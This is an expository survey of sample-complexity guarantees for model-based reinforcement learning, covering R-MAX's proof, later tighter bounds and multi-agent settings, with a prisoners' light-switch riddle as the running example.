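# Sample-complexity guarantees for model-based reinforcement learning in partially observable multi-agent problems

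## The decision problems and what a sample-complexity guarantee promises

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour. Trials can be expensive, for instance when the agent controls a robot, so theorists ask how many a learning algorithm needs. A sample-complexity guarantee is a theorem that sets an upper limit on that number. It holds for every problem in some class, and the limit depends only on a few measurements of the problem, such as how many different situations can arise. R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) is the best-known algorithm that builds a model of its surroundings and has such a guarantee. *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) adapts the R-MAX proof to teams whose members each see only part of what is going on.

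What a theorem of this kind is worth depends on the class of problems it covers and on what exactly it counts.

### Five decision problems

The simplest class is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, one probability distribution over rewards and another over next states. At every step the agent sees the current state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it earns on average. Many results concern episodes of H steps, after which the problem restarts. In others, the process runs forever and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is then roughly equivalent to H.

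The example throughout is a puzzle that Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) turned into a learning problem in *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*. Each day a warden picks one of three prisoners at random, possibly the same one as the day before, and puts him in a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on and may turn it on, turn it off, do nothing, or announce that all three have visited. The prisoners can communicate only through the switch. A correct announcement earns the team +1 and a false one −1, and either ends the episode. In Zhang and colleagues' version, an episode without an announcement ends after six days with a reward of 0.

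The state consists of the switch's position, today's visitor, and the record of who has visited. That makes 2 × 3 × 2³ = 48 combinations, or 24 if today's visitor always counts as having visited. If a single controller sees the whole state and chooses the visitor's action, the riddle is a trivial MDP. The controller announces as soon as the record is complete and never needs the light. The expected reward is 20/27, or about 0.74, which is the probability that all three prisoners visit within six days.

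A **Markov game** has several agents. They all see the state and act at the same time, and their joint action (one action for each agent) determines the rewards and the next state. With four actions per prisoner there are A = 4³ = 64 joint actions, but only four are possible in any one state because the two men in their cells can do nothing. Agents in a Markov game may have different rewards. When they do, no single joint policy is best, so theorists look for an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

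A **partially observable MDP**, or POMDP, has a single agent that cannot see the state directly and instead receives an observation that carries some information about it. If two of the prisoners follow fixed rules that depend only on the day, the light and whether they have been in the room before, the remaining prisoner faces a POMDP. Each day he observes one of O = 3 things: he is in his cell, in the room with the light on, or in the room with the light off. One observation gives him little information, so he has to act on his history, the sequence of his observations and actions so far in the episode. If he knows the other two men's rules, he can use that history to compute the probability of each hidden state.

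If all three prisoners choose their policies, the problem becomes a **decentralised POMDP** (Dec-POMDP), in which the agents share one reward and each acts only on its own history. Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues point out in *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that an agent can usually no longer work out those probabilities from what it has seen. What the light means depends on the policies the other prisoners have chosen. Zhang and colleagues make the same point by treating each agent's policy as, in effect, part of the other agents' observation function.

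One joint policy for the riddle earns 20/27, as much as the all-seeing controller. The visitor on day one turns the light off. After that, "off" means one man has visited and "on" means two have. A newcomer who finds the light off turns it on, a newcomer who finds it on makes the announcement, and a returning visitor leaves it alone. A team that ignores the light does worse. If the visitor on day six always announces, the value is 13/27, or about 0.48. It rises to 128/243, about 0.53, if he keeps quiet whenever he was in the room on at least four of the five earlier days, since the other two cannot then both have visited.

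Finding the good policy by search is another matter. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, counted the possibilities. By day t a prisoner may have had any of 3^t observation histories, which comes to 1,092 over six days. With four options at each, one prisoner has 4^1092 policies and the team has 4^3276, a number with nearly two thousand digits. (The count is somewhat generous, since a man in his cell has only one option.)

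The last of the five, the **partially observable Markov game** (POMG), is a Dec-POMDP in which each agent may have its own reward. If the warden freed only the prisoner who made the correct announcement, each prisoner would have a reason to use the light to mislead the others.

### Learning and planning

*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) distinguishes how much data an agent must collect from how much computation it needs to use that data. In the riddle, learning means finding out what each action does in each of the 24 states, and each observed day in the prison is a sample. Planning means using those facts to choose a joint policy. It may take an enormous amount of computation, and the worst case is far harder for teams than for a single agent, but it requires no more days of observation.

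A sample-complexity theorem can therefore hold for an algorithm that needs too much computation or memory to run. In *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) call an algorithm "efficient" only if its computation and memory are polynomial too, and omit the word when they bound only the number of samples.

Model-based methods separate learning from planning most sharply. They estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from counts, then plan in the estimated model. Model-free methods instead adjust a policy, or a table of how good each action is, directly from experience. A model-based learner has more numbers to estimate, since a full table of transition probabilities has S²A entries and a table of action values has SA. But it can reuse the model. The prison's transition probabilities don't depend on the prisoners' policies, so one good model is enough to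 evaluate all 4^3276 of them.

A guarantee also depends on how the learner may collect its samples. Kakade distinguishes several kinds of access. In the most restrictive, the agent learns from a single unbroken sequence of experience. A less restrictive kind lets it restart from states drawn from a fixed distribution, much as each new episode does. The least restrictive is a generative model, a simulator that produces a next state for any state and action the learner chooses. A generative model removes the problem of exploration because the learner can sample from a rare state without first having to reach it. A bound proved for a generative model therefore does not automatically hold for an agent that must reach states through its own actions.

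### Three measures of sample complexity

Kakade's own measure, as Strehl and colleagues state it, counts bad steps. At time t the learner is in state s_t and follows whatever its algorithm prescribes from there on. The step is bad if

V^(A_t)(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε,

where the left side is the expected future reward of the algorithm 𝒜 as it stands at time t (written A_t here; it has nothing to do with the number of actions), V* is the best achievable from the same state, and ε is the allowed shortfall. The sample complexity of exploration is the total number of bad steps over the learner's whole unending run. An algorithm is **PAC-MDP**, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes", if for every ε and δ that total stays below a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ), with probability at least 1−δ. For problems with episodes, Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic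 Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, count bad episodes instead, with H in the place of 1/(1−γ).

This is a weaker promise than it sounds. Suppose a theorem guarantees, with 95% probability, that at most 1,000 episodes of the switch riddle will fall more than ε = 0.1 short of the best value. Here are four learners that all comply, with the expected reward each one loses over a million episodes:

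| What the learner does | Bad episodes | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Announces falsely on day one for 1,000 episodes, then plays perfectly | 1,000 | 1,741 |
| Announces on day six regardless for 1,000 episodes, then plays perfectly | 1,000 | 259 |
| Plays perfectly for 999,000 episodes, then announces falsely on day one for 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,741 |
| Plays a policy 0.05 short of the best, for ever | 0 | 50,000 |

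The first two learners differ only in how bad their bad episodes are, which the theorem does not limit. Someone watching the third learner would see 999,000 perfect episodes with no warning of what came next. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *Policy Certificates* that such bounds "do not tell us when mistakes happen". They propose that the algorithm give, before each episode, an upper limit on how far its current policy can be from the best. The fourth learner loses the most, even though it never makes a mistake in the theorem's sense.

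The choice of ε matters just as much. At ε = 0.3, the crude plan of announcing on day six counts as near-optimal because it falls only 0.26 short of the optimum, so a learner could satisfy the guarantee without discovering what the light is for.

The definition has another limitation when the process runs without restarting. It compares the learner with the best that anyone could do *from the learner's current state*, so a learner that blunders into a dead end where no reward is available makes no more bad steps after that. Kakade says explicitly that his guarantee covers only the states the agent happens to visit.

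The second measure of sample complexity is the number of episodes before the learner stops and returns a policy, which must be within ε of the best with probability at least 1−δ. Domingues and colleagues call this best-policy identification. It settles when learning has finished, but it doesn't count how well the learner performs before then, which is fine in a simulator and much less so in a clinic.

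**Regret** adds up the losses, as the last column of the table does. Over K episodes it is

Reg(K) = Σ_k [V*(s₁ᵏ) − V^(π_k)(s₁ᵏ)],

where π_k is the policy the learner plays in episode k and s₁ᵏ is the state in which that episode starts. For one agent that sees the state, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, proved that expected regret need grow no faster than a constant times √(H³SAK) once K is large, which matches the known lower limit up to that constant. Dividing by K gives an average loss per episode that shrinks like 1/√K: four times as many episodes, half the average loss.

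Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) note in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones, and that an algorithm with the best possible regret bound may still fail as badly as possible infinitely often, at ever longer intervals. They also proved that guarantees of low regret and of finitely many mistakes can be incompatible. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds. To keep its expected regret growing more slowly than the number of plays, whatever the odds, it must keep occasionally trying the machine that looks worse, and so it makes infinitely many mistakes. To make only finitely many mistakes, it must eventually stop trying that machine. There is then some chance that it has settled permanently on the wrong one, which makes its expected regret grow in proportion to the number of plays.

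Dann and colleagues propose Uniform-PAC as a solution. It bounds the number of bad episodes for every ε simultaneously, with a single overall probability of failure. This rules out the fourth learner in the table and implies a high-probability regret bound, though not a bound on expected regret. Most guarantees for teams are of the older kinds, so it helps to check which quantity each theorem bounds.

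### What "polynomial" covers

A bound is polynomial in a quantity if it grows no faster than some fixed power of that quantity. For example, a bound proportional to S²A/ε² quadruples when the number of states S doubles or the allowed shortfall ε halves. An exponential bound is multiplied by a constant factor each time the quantity grows by one, so the number of samples it calls for soon becomes impractical.

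S counts states, but people usually describe a problem by its features, such as whether the door is open, whether the battery is low, or whether this prisoner has visited. A problem with k yes-or-no features has 2^k states, so 30 features give about a billion. A bound polynomial in S is then exponential in k, which people would naturally call the size of the problem.

The riddle has this difficulty. With n prisoners it has n × 2^n states, counted as before: 24 for three prisoners, 10,240 for ten, and about 10^32 for the hundred in the original puzzle. The formal number of joint actions is 4^n, which passes a million at ten prisoners. A guarantee "polynomial in the number of states and joint actions" holds for the hundred-prisoner riddle, but these numbers are too large for it to be useful.

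Hiding the state makes the problem harder. Treating each history as a state turns any POMDP into an MDP, and the theorems for MDPs then apply, but the number of histories grows exponentially with H. If we count only observations, the lone prisoner has 1,092 possible histories over six days and more than five billion over twenty.

Theorists reduce these numbers by assuming more about the problem or by accepting a worse dependence on another quantity. Strehl and colleagues list several kinds of structure that can cut the sample complexity exponentially. In a factored MDP, for example, each feature's next value depends on only a few others, so the learner can estimate many small tables instead of one enormous one. Planning in such a model is still computationally difficult, according to *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated reading list. Kakade describes methods by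 Kearns, Mansour and Ng that make a trade he calls "important, yet harsh". The number of samples these methods need does not depend on S but grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

### Centralised training, decentralised execution

The remaining assumption is centralised training with decentralised execution, which means the learning algorithm can use information that the finished policies will not have. Zhang and colleagues let the algorithm see the state and every agent's actions during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own history. In the riddle, the prisoners would rehearse in a mock prison where someone writes down the switch position, the visitor and the visiting record each day, and then enter the real prison with only their memorised rules.

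Foerster and colleagues defend the arrangement as practical because many real problems allow it, though not all. Engineers can, for example, train a group of robots in a simulator. Recording the state greatly reduces the number of samples needed, because the learner only has to fill in tables for the prison's 24 states, just as in an MDP. The partial observability that makes the team's task hard then affects only planning, which requires computation but no samples.

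"Centralised" can also mean, more weakly, that the agents pool their observations during training while the state stays hidden. In the riddle the difference is slight, because the three prisoners' pooled records show who visited on each day and whether he found the light on or off. The difference is larger in other problems. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a light that comes on ten steps after somebody flips the switch, with a countdown that no agent can see. A learner with access to the state can predict the next step from the countdown, but one with access only to the agents' observations and actions has to keep track of at least ten past steps. Pooling cannot recover information about the state that leaves no trace in any agent's observations.

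## Proofs for one agent that sees the state

Early theorems about reinforcement learning mostly guaranteed success only in the limit. For example, Q-learning, which adjusts a table of action values after every step, converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This result does not bound the number of trials or provide a way to arrange them. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the first finite bound for general MDPs in which the agent cannot return to a starting state at will.

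Their algorithm, E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), divides the states into known and unknown. A state becomes known once the agent has tried each action there often enough to trust the observed frequencies. In an unknown state the agent takes whichever action it has tried least. In a known state it makes two plans, using a model that contains the known states and one extra state. The extra state stands for all the unknown states, and the agent can never leave it. The exploitation plan maximises reward and gives the extra state zero reward. The exploration plan ignores reward and maximises the probability of reaching the extra state within T steps. The agent follows the exploitation plan if its value is within ε/2 of the best achievable, and the exploration plan otherwise.

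One of these plans always works. If the best policy for the real problem earns nearly all its reward inside the known states, the exploitation plan can do about as well. Otherwise, that policy must leave the known states fairly often, and the exploration plan can leave them at least as often. The test requires knowing the best achievable value, which a learner normally wouldn't, but Kearns and Singh remove this requirement later in the paper.

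### How R-MAX works

R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) needs only one plan. It keeps the extra state but gives it the highest possible reward, so an agent that maximises reward in the model will also seek out what it does not know. Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote the algorithm for games against an adversary, and an MDP is the case where the adversary has a single action. For one agent, the algorithm runs as follows.

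1. The agent starts with a model in which every action in every state pays Rmax, the highest possible reward, and leads to a fictitious state where every action pays Rmax for ever.
2. It computes the policy that earns the most in this model over the next T steps, and follows it.
3. Each time it tries a pair (one action in one state), it records the next state. On the first try it also records the reward, which the original algorithm assumes to be the same every time.
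4. When a pair has K1 recorded next states, the agent marks it as known, replaces the fictitious transition with the observed frequencies, and plans again.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that this kind of optimism works. Other researchers had already used it, and textbooks had treated it as a useful heuristic.

Strehl and colleagues analyse a version in which rewards may be random, so the agent averages them too. The model's entry for a state-action pair changes only at the pair's m-th visit. A state keeps the maximal value until the agent has tried each of its actions m times, so the agent has to solve its model at most S times in the whole run.

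In the switch riddle, a controller that sees the whole state has 24 states and four actions, which gives 96 state-action pairs. In 18 of the states, somebody has yet to visit, so an announcement would be false. The controller may make up to m false announcements in each of those 18 states before the model reflects that announcing there is a mistake. One would be enough because the outcome is certain, but the algorithm has to allow for random outcomes.

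The theorem compares R-MAX with the best policy whose ε-return mixing time is at most T. A policy's ε-return mixing time is the smallest number of steps after which its average reward stays within ε of its long-run average, whatever the starting state. The limit is needed because Brafman and Tennenholtz measure success by the average reward per step in a process that never restarts, and some policies take a long time to reach their long-run average. Kearns and Singh illustrate this delay with an example that has two states and no choices. The first state gives no reward and leads to the second with a small probability at each step; the second gives a reward at every step forever. If that probability is 0.01 and the reward is 1, the agent needs 100 steps on average to reach the second state, and its average reward since the start comes within 0.1 of the long-run value only after 1,000 steps.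 No learner could do better, because the agent has no choices to make. If T is unknown, the agent can run the algorithm with T = 1, then T = 2, and so on, and the later phases eventually make up for the early ones.

### The proof

The proof compares three MDPs. M is the real problem. M_K has the true transition probabilities for the known pairs and sends every unknown pair to the fictitious best state. L is the learner's model, which is M_K with observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. U(π, M) is the average reward per step that policy π earns in M over the next T steps.

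The simulation lemma bounds the difference between M_K and L. If two models have the same rewards and their transition probabilities differ by at most α, then any policy's T-step average reward differs between them by at most S·T·α·Rmax. To prove this, we run the policy in one model for the first i steps and in the other for the rest. Increasing i by one changes the model at a single step. The probabilities of the S possible next states at that step change by at most α each, so the probabilities of all possible paths change by at most S·α in total. After T such changes, the policy runs entirely in the other model, and the total change is at most S·T·α. Every path has an average reward between 0 and Rmax, so the policy's average reward changes by at most S·T·α·Rmax. If α = ε/(2·S·T·Rmax), this bound is ε/2 for every policy.

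Kearns and Singh's original version of the lemma requires α to shrink with the square of ε/(S·T·Rmax), and their threshold for a known state grows with the fourth power of S·T·Rmax/ε. Brafman and Tennenholtz's sharper version of the lemma is one reason R-MAX has the better bound.

Optimism is easy to prove because M_K differs from M only by replacing some outcomes with the best possible outcome. Every policy, including the optimal one, therefore has at least as high a value in M_K as in M.

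It remains to connect the value the agent expects with the value it gets. M and M_K are identical along any path that avoids unknown pairs. If p is the probability that the agent's policy reaches an unknown pair within T steps, its value in M_K can exceed its value in M by at most p·Rmax. Let π be the policy that R-MAX follows and π* the best policy. Then:

| Inequality | Reason |
|---|---|
| U(π, M) ≥ U(π, M_K) − p·Rmax | M and M_K agree unless π meets an unknown pair |
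| U(π, M_K) ≥ U(π, L) − ε/2 | Simulation lemma |
| U(π, L) ≥ U(π*, L) | π is the best policy in the learner's model |
| U(π*, L) ≥ U(π*, M_K) − ε/2 | Simulation lemma |
| U(π*, M_K) ≥ U(π*, M) | Optimism |

Together these give U(π, M) ≥ U(π*, M) − ε − p·Rmax. If p is below ε/Rmax, the policy is within 2ε of the best, as required by the theorem. Otherwise the agent reaches an unknown pair in the next T steps with probability at least ε/Rmax. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this "implicit explore or exploit" because the agent does one or the other without having to determine which.

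The polynomial bound comes from counting visits to unknown pairs. There are S·A pairs, and each becomes known after at most K1 visits, so the agent can visit unknown pairs at most S·A·K1 times. Every T-step phase in which its policy is not near-optimal has at least an ε/Rmax chance of visiting an unknown pair, so the expected number of such phases is at most S·A·K1·Rmax/ε. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sum of many random outcomes is likely to stray from its average, turns this into a bound that holds with high probability. Brafman and Tennenholtz divide the failure probability δ equally among three kinds of failure: inaccurate observed frequencies, too few successful explorations, and low rewards under a good policy.

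The proofs also guarantee a high average reward over the whole run, including the time spent learning. After learning, the agent must therefore continue for about Rmax/ε times as many phases as it spent learning, so that the early losses have little effect on the average.

### The size of the original threshold

The threshold in the 2002 paper is

K1 = max( (4·S·T·Rmax/ε)³, −6·ln³(δ/(6·S·k²)) ) + 1,

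where k is the number of actions per player. (For one agent k² could be k, which changes only the logarithm.) Take a very small problem with S = 10, k = 2, T = 10, Rmax = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The first expression is 4,000³, so K1 is about 6.4 × 10¹⁰. The second is only about 3,650. One could reduce the allowed failure probability to about 10⁻⁹⁵⁰ before it made any difference to the answer.

With 20 pairs, one agent may visit unknown pairs 1.3 × 10¹² times. A phase may have only a one-in-ten chance of producing such a visit, so the count allows about 1.3 × 10¹³ phases of ten steps. A simulator running a million steps a second would take four years to run them. T = 10 is also optimistic, since K1 would be a million times larger with the mixing time of 1,000 from the two-state example.

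Much of K1's size comes from slack in the proof. The simulation lemma, when allowed an error of ε/2, requires each transition probability to be accurate to within 1/2,000. The formula for K1 has a 4 where the argument needs a 2, which makes K1 eight times larger. The cube in the formula increases K1 far more. The error in an observed frequency shrinks roughly as 1/√K1, but Brafman and Tennenholtz, who needed only a polynomial bound, used a looser statement in which it shrinks as the cube root of 1/K1. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tool, gives about 2 × 10⁷ visits for the same accuracy and a similar failure probability, roughly 3,000 times fewer.

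### Tighter bounds and a lower limit

Strehl and colleagues reworked the argument for discounted rewards, where values can be as large as 1/(1−γ) and no mixing time is necessary. They showed that the same proof covers any algorithm that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, provided three things hold:

- The estimates never fall more than ε below the true optimum.
- The estimates are within ε of what the current policy would earn in a model that is right about the known pairs.
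- The number of changes to the estimates, plus the number of visits to unknown pairs, stays below some limit ζ.

The number of steps on which such a learner is worse than 4ε-optimal is then at most of the order of ζ/(ε(1−γ)²), ignoring logarithms.

For R-MAX, ζ is S·A·m, and m must be of the order of S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴). Multiplying out gives

S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶).

Two of the three factors of 1/ε come from estimating probabilities. The third arises because a bad policy may have only a small chance, proportional to ε, of reaching anything new. The bound can shrink if the agent starts with an upper limit on the value of each state-action pair, instead of assuming that any pair might have the highest possible value. The agent then never needs to try pairs whose upper limit is clearly below the optimum, and Strehl and colleagues' refined bound leaves them out.

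They also proved a lower bound for learners whose policy is deterministic and changes only in the state just visited. On some MDP, every such learner must take at least on the order of (SA/ε²)·ln(S/δ) bad steps. They expect the bound to hold without those restrictions. The hard MDP is a collection of slot-machine problems. In each ordinary state, one action gives a reward of 0.5 + ε for certain. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, except that one of them may do so with probability 0.5 + 2ε. After each play the process moves to a random ordinary state. It takes on the order of 1/ε² plays to distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.5 + 2ε. The learner must do this for nearly every state-action pair, and plays in one state give no information about the others.

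R-MAX's upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of S, a factor of 1/ε and several powers of the horizon, so at least one of the bounds is loose. The factor of S was the most puzzling because a model-free algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, did not have it. Delayed Q-learning stores no transition probabilities. It waits until it has tried a state-action pair m times, then updates that pair's value with the average of what it observed. Strehl and colleagues give its bound as SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸), which is worse than R-MAX's in ε and the horizon but linear in S. One would expect a model to help, since the planner can immediately use a discovery in one state to revise its plans in all the others.

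### Why a whole distribution costs a factor of S

R-MAX's m contains an S because the proof requires the entire estimated distribution over next states to be accurate. The error is the sum of the discrepancies in all S probabilities, which is small only if the estimate is accurate for every *set* of next states at once. There are 2^S such sets. To guarantee accuracy for all of them with high probability, the proof uses an m that grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, and ln(2^S) is proportional to S.

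A planner uses the estimated transition distribution only to compute the average value of the next state. This average is a single number, so the estimate can be much less accurate than if the planner needed the whole distribution. For any one value function fixed in advance, the number of samples needed to estimate the average does not depend on S.

Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 1,000 times. About 37% of the states will never have come up, and the absolute errors in the estimated probabilities will add up to about 0.74, out of a maximum of 2. This is a poor estimate of the distribution. But if each state has a value between 0 and 1, fixed before the agent collects the data, the estimated average value will typically be off by less than 0.02.

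The difficulty is the requirement that the values be fixed beforehand. Suppose someone looks at the data and then assigns the value 1 to every state that never came up and 0 to the rest. The estimated average is then 0, but the true average is about 0.37. A learning algorithm computes its value function from the same data it uses to estimate the transitions, so its proof has to rule out this kind of coincidence.

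Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, did it with fresh data. Their variant of R-MAX, called Mormax, continues to collect samples for a pair after it has become known. Whenever it has a new batch of m, it considers re-estimating the transitions from that batch alone, and does so only if the pair's estimated value has dropped appreciably since the last time. The value function therefore exists before the batch that tests it. Because each update at a pair lowers a number that cannot go below zero, the algorithm makes only polynomially many updates and meets only polynomially many value functions. The logarithm of that number is small. The bound on bad steps is

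SA / (ε²(1−γ)⁶),

which has lost a factor of S and a factor of 1/ε. So the quadratic dependence on S was a product of the analysis and the way R-MAX reuses its data, and models as such do not require it.

The drawback is that Mormax discards old samples, which Szita and Szepesvári consider wasteful and perhaps unnecessary. The constants are also large. For the ten-state problem with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (10% of the maximum value, as before), their formula gives a batch of about 2.7 × 10⁸ samples. That is more than ten times what R-MAX would need with Hoeffding's inequality, although the two criteria are not quite the same. Mormax's better dependence on S does not help much when S is only 10. Szita and Szepesvári call such bounds, including their own, "extremely conservative" and note that people use much smaller values of m in practice.

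In many problems the extra factor doesn't arise. Strehl and colleagues point out that it disappears if each pair can lead to only a few next states. In the riddle there are three, one for each possible visitor the next day. There would still be three even if the prison had a million states, as long as there were still three possible visitors.

### The present limits for episodic learning

Most recent work concerns episodes of H steps. In this setting, a learner can avoid Mormax's wasted samples by treating the optimal value function, which is fixed but unknown, separately from its current estimate of that function. The remaining error shrinks as the estimate improves. The UCBVI algorithm used this approach to reach the best possible rate for large numbers of episodes. However, its regret has a second term, proportional to S²A, that dominates for about the first S³AH³ episodes, a period called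 the burn-in.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed it. They proved that a model-based algorithm called Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP) has regret of at most about

min{ √(SAH³K), HK }

after K episodes, and that it finds an ε-optimal policy within about SAH³/ε² episodes. Up to logarithms, no algorithm can do better, and this is true for every K and every ε. The best earlier results needed min{SAH⁵, S³AH} episodes before they became optimal. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is 10¹² episodes, so for most purposes the earlier guarantees were optimal only on paper.

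MVP is still recognisably a descendant of R-MAX, but it replaces the sharp line between known and unknown with a bonus that fades. For fixed rewards, the agent adds to the estimated value of each pair a quantity of the form

c₁·√(Var·ln(1/δ′)/N) + c₂·H·ln(1/δ′)/N,

where N is the number of visits in the latest batch, δ′ is a small fraction of δ, and Var is the variance of the next state's estimated value. A pair whose next states are all about equally good gets a small bonus even if its transitions are very random, because mistakes about them would hardly matter.

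The agent recomputes its model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair reaches a power of two, and then uses just the most recent half of that pair's samples, so each estimated distribution changes at most log₂K times. This limits the number of model histories the proof must consider, and therefore the number of value functions the data could have produced. The proof can then cover all of them without adding a factor of S, even when the number of samples grows only in proportion to S and the learner has never seen most of the entries in its S²-sized transition tables.

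One factor of H in the bound comes from allowing the transition probabilities to differ at each step of the episode, which leaves H separate tables to learn. Another two come from letting the total reward be as large as H. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that if the best policy's expected reward is only v* per episode, the expected regret falls to about √(SAH²K·v*), which is meaningfully lower for problems with a single small reward at the end.

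For the riddle's controller, S = 24, A = 4 and H = 6. Rescaling the rewards so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 6 turns a shortfall of 0.1 into ε = 0.3, so SAH³/ε² is about 230,000 episodes. This figure leaves out constants and logarithms, which are not small. With 230,000 episodes, δ = 0.05 and the published algorithm's constants, the bonus alone exceeds the highest possible value until a pair has about 2,500 visits in its latest batch. Until then, the agent treats the pair much as R-MAX treats an unknown one.

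In these bounds, a learner that has to reach states through its own actions needs surprisingly few extra samples. The order SAH³/ε² is the best possible even with a generative model, which lets the learner sample any state-action pair at will. The corresponding lower bound for discounted problems is SA/((1−γ)³ε²). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a generative model, estimating the transitions and planning in the estimated model matches this bound up to logarithmic factors at every level of accuracy.

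The table applies the main formulas to the ten-state problem, with two actions, a horizon of 10 and ε = 1. It ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so it is useful for comparing the formulas but not for estimating how many samples the problem would require.

| Result | What it counts | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX, 2009 analysis | Bad steps | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Delayed Q-learning | Bad steps | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | 2 × 10⁹ |
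| Mormax | Bad steps | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) | 2 × 10⁷ |
| MVP | Episodes of 10 steps before it returns a policy | SAH³/ε² | 2 × 10⁴ |
| Discounted lower limit | Samples from a generative model | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 2 × 10⁴ |

Work in 2026 has mostly addressed the remaining gaps. In addition to the regret result described earlier, Zamir and colleagues obtained the first algorithm for best-policy identification that matches the lower bound H³SA·ln(1/δ)/ε² without additional logarithms. A learner can also do without a bonus by using posterior sampling, in which it draws one model at random from those that its data make plausible and acts as if that model were true. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this achieves the optimal leading term, up to logarithms, for regret averaged over a prior distribution of problems. The result doesn't cover regret on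 the worst problem.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, proved that long episodes are asymptotically no harder than short ones when the transition probabilities are the same at every step and the total reward is at most 1. Their algorithm needs about SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε episodes, and H does not appear even inside a logarithm. As in the previous subsection, the difficulty is that a single estimated distribution must be accurate for H different value functions, one for each number of steps remaining. Covering them one by one adds a factor of log H, and covering every possible function adds a factor of S. They avoided both factors by using the fact that the best achievable value can only fall as fewer steps remain, so after rounding there are few distinct functions to cover.

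Their bound is only a theoretical result for now because its second term, S⁸A³/ε, is so large. With ten states and two actions, that term is larger than SA/ε² unless ε is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. An older bound they list, about (SA/ε² + S²A/ε)·log H, is far smaller for any likely episode length. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the S⁸A³ factor can be reduced or removed.

*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that about SAH³·log M/ε² episodes are enough to find a good policy for each of M different reward functions, so a thousand reward functions require only about ten times as many episodes as two. The extra factor of S does return if the learner must be ready for any reward function, as Steier (2025) notes in a survey of the field, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. This fits the earlier count, in which accuracy multiplies the number of episodes by roughly the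 logarithm of the number of value functions for which the model must be right. When that includes all value functions, the logarithm is of the order of S.

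## Proofs for several agents that all see the state

The R-MAX theorem of 2002 covers two-player zero-sum Markov games, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. Brafman and Tennenholtz later used its single-agent case to prove a theorem about teams.

### Learning against an opponent

In a game, the learner keeps one table entry for each pair of state and joint action. With S states and two players who each have k actions, the table has S·k² entries. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the learner always recognises the state, sees the opponent's action and both rewards after each step, and knows the highest possible reward. They assume nothing about how the opponent chooses actions. The learner aims for the value of the game, which is the highest average reward that a policy can guarantee against every opponent.

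E3 does not extend easily to this setting because it decides explicitly when to explore. The opponent partly controls the next state, so it may be able to keep an exploring agent away from everything unknown while giving it very little reward. R-MAX has a single policy, which maximises the guaranteed reward in the optimistic model. If the opponent keeps the agent among known entries, the agent still gets at least the guaranteed reward, because the model is accurate for those entries. The opponent can push the reward lower only by letting the agent reach unknown entries, and each entry becomes known after K1 visits.

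For example, in a one-state game with deterministic rewards between 0 and 1, the agent knows an entry of the reward table after one play.

| Agent's reward | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Up | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Agent plays Down | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The value of this game is about 0.39, which the agent can guarantee on average by playing Up with probability 2/7. Suppose the opponent always plays Left. The agent tries Up and Down once each, still treats every entry in the right-hand column as 1, and settles on Up. It never learns the true entries in that column, but it gets 0.6 a round, more than the value of the game. If the opponent switches to Right, the agent gets 0.1, records it, and starts to mix Up and Down. It soon learns the last entry, and from then on it averages about 0.39 a round whatever the opponent does.

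The general proof uses the earlier chain of inequalities, with the opponent's policy held fixed. The simulation lemma holds for any pair of policies. If p is the probability that the two players reach an unknown entry within T steps, the agent's average reward falls short of the game's value by at most ε + p·Rmax. Counting visits to unknown entries then gives a polynomial bound as before, with k² in place of k.

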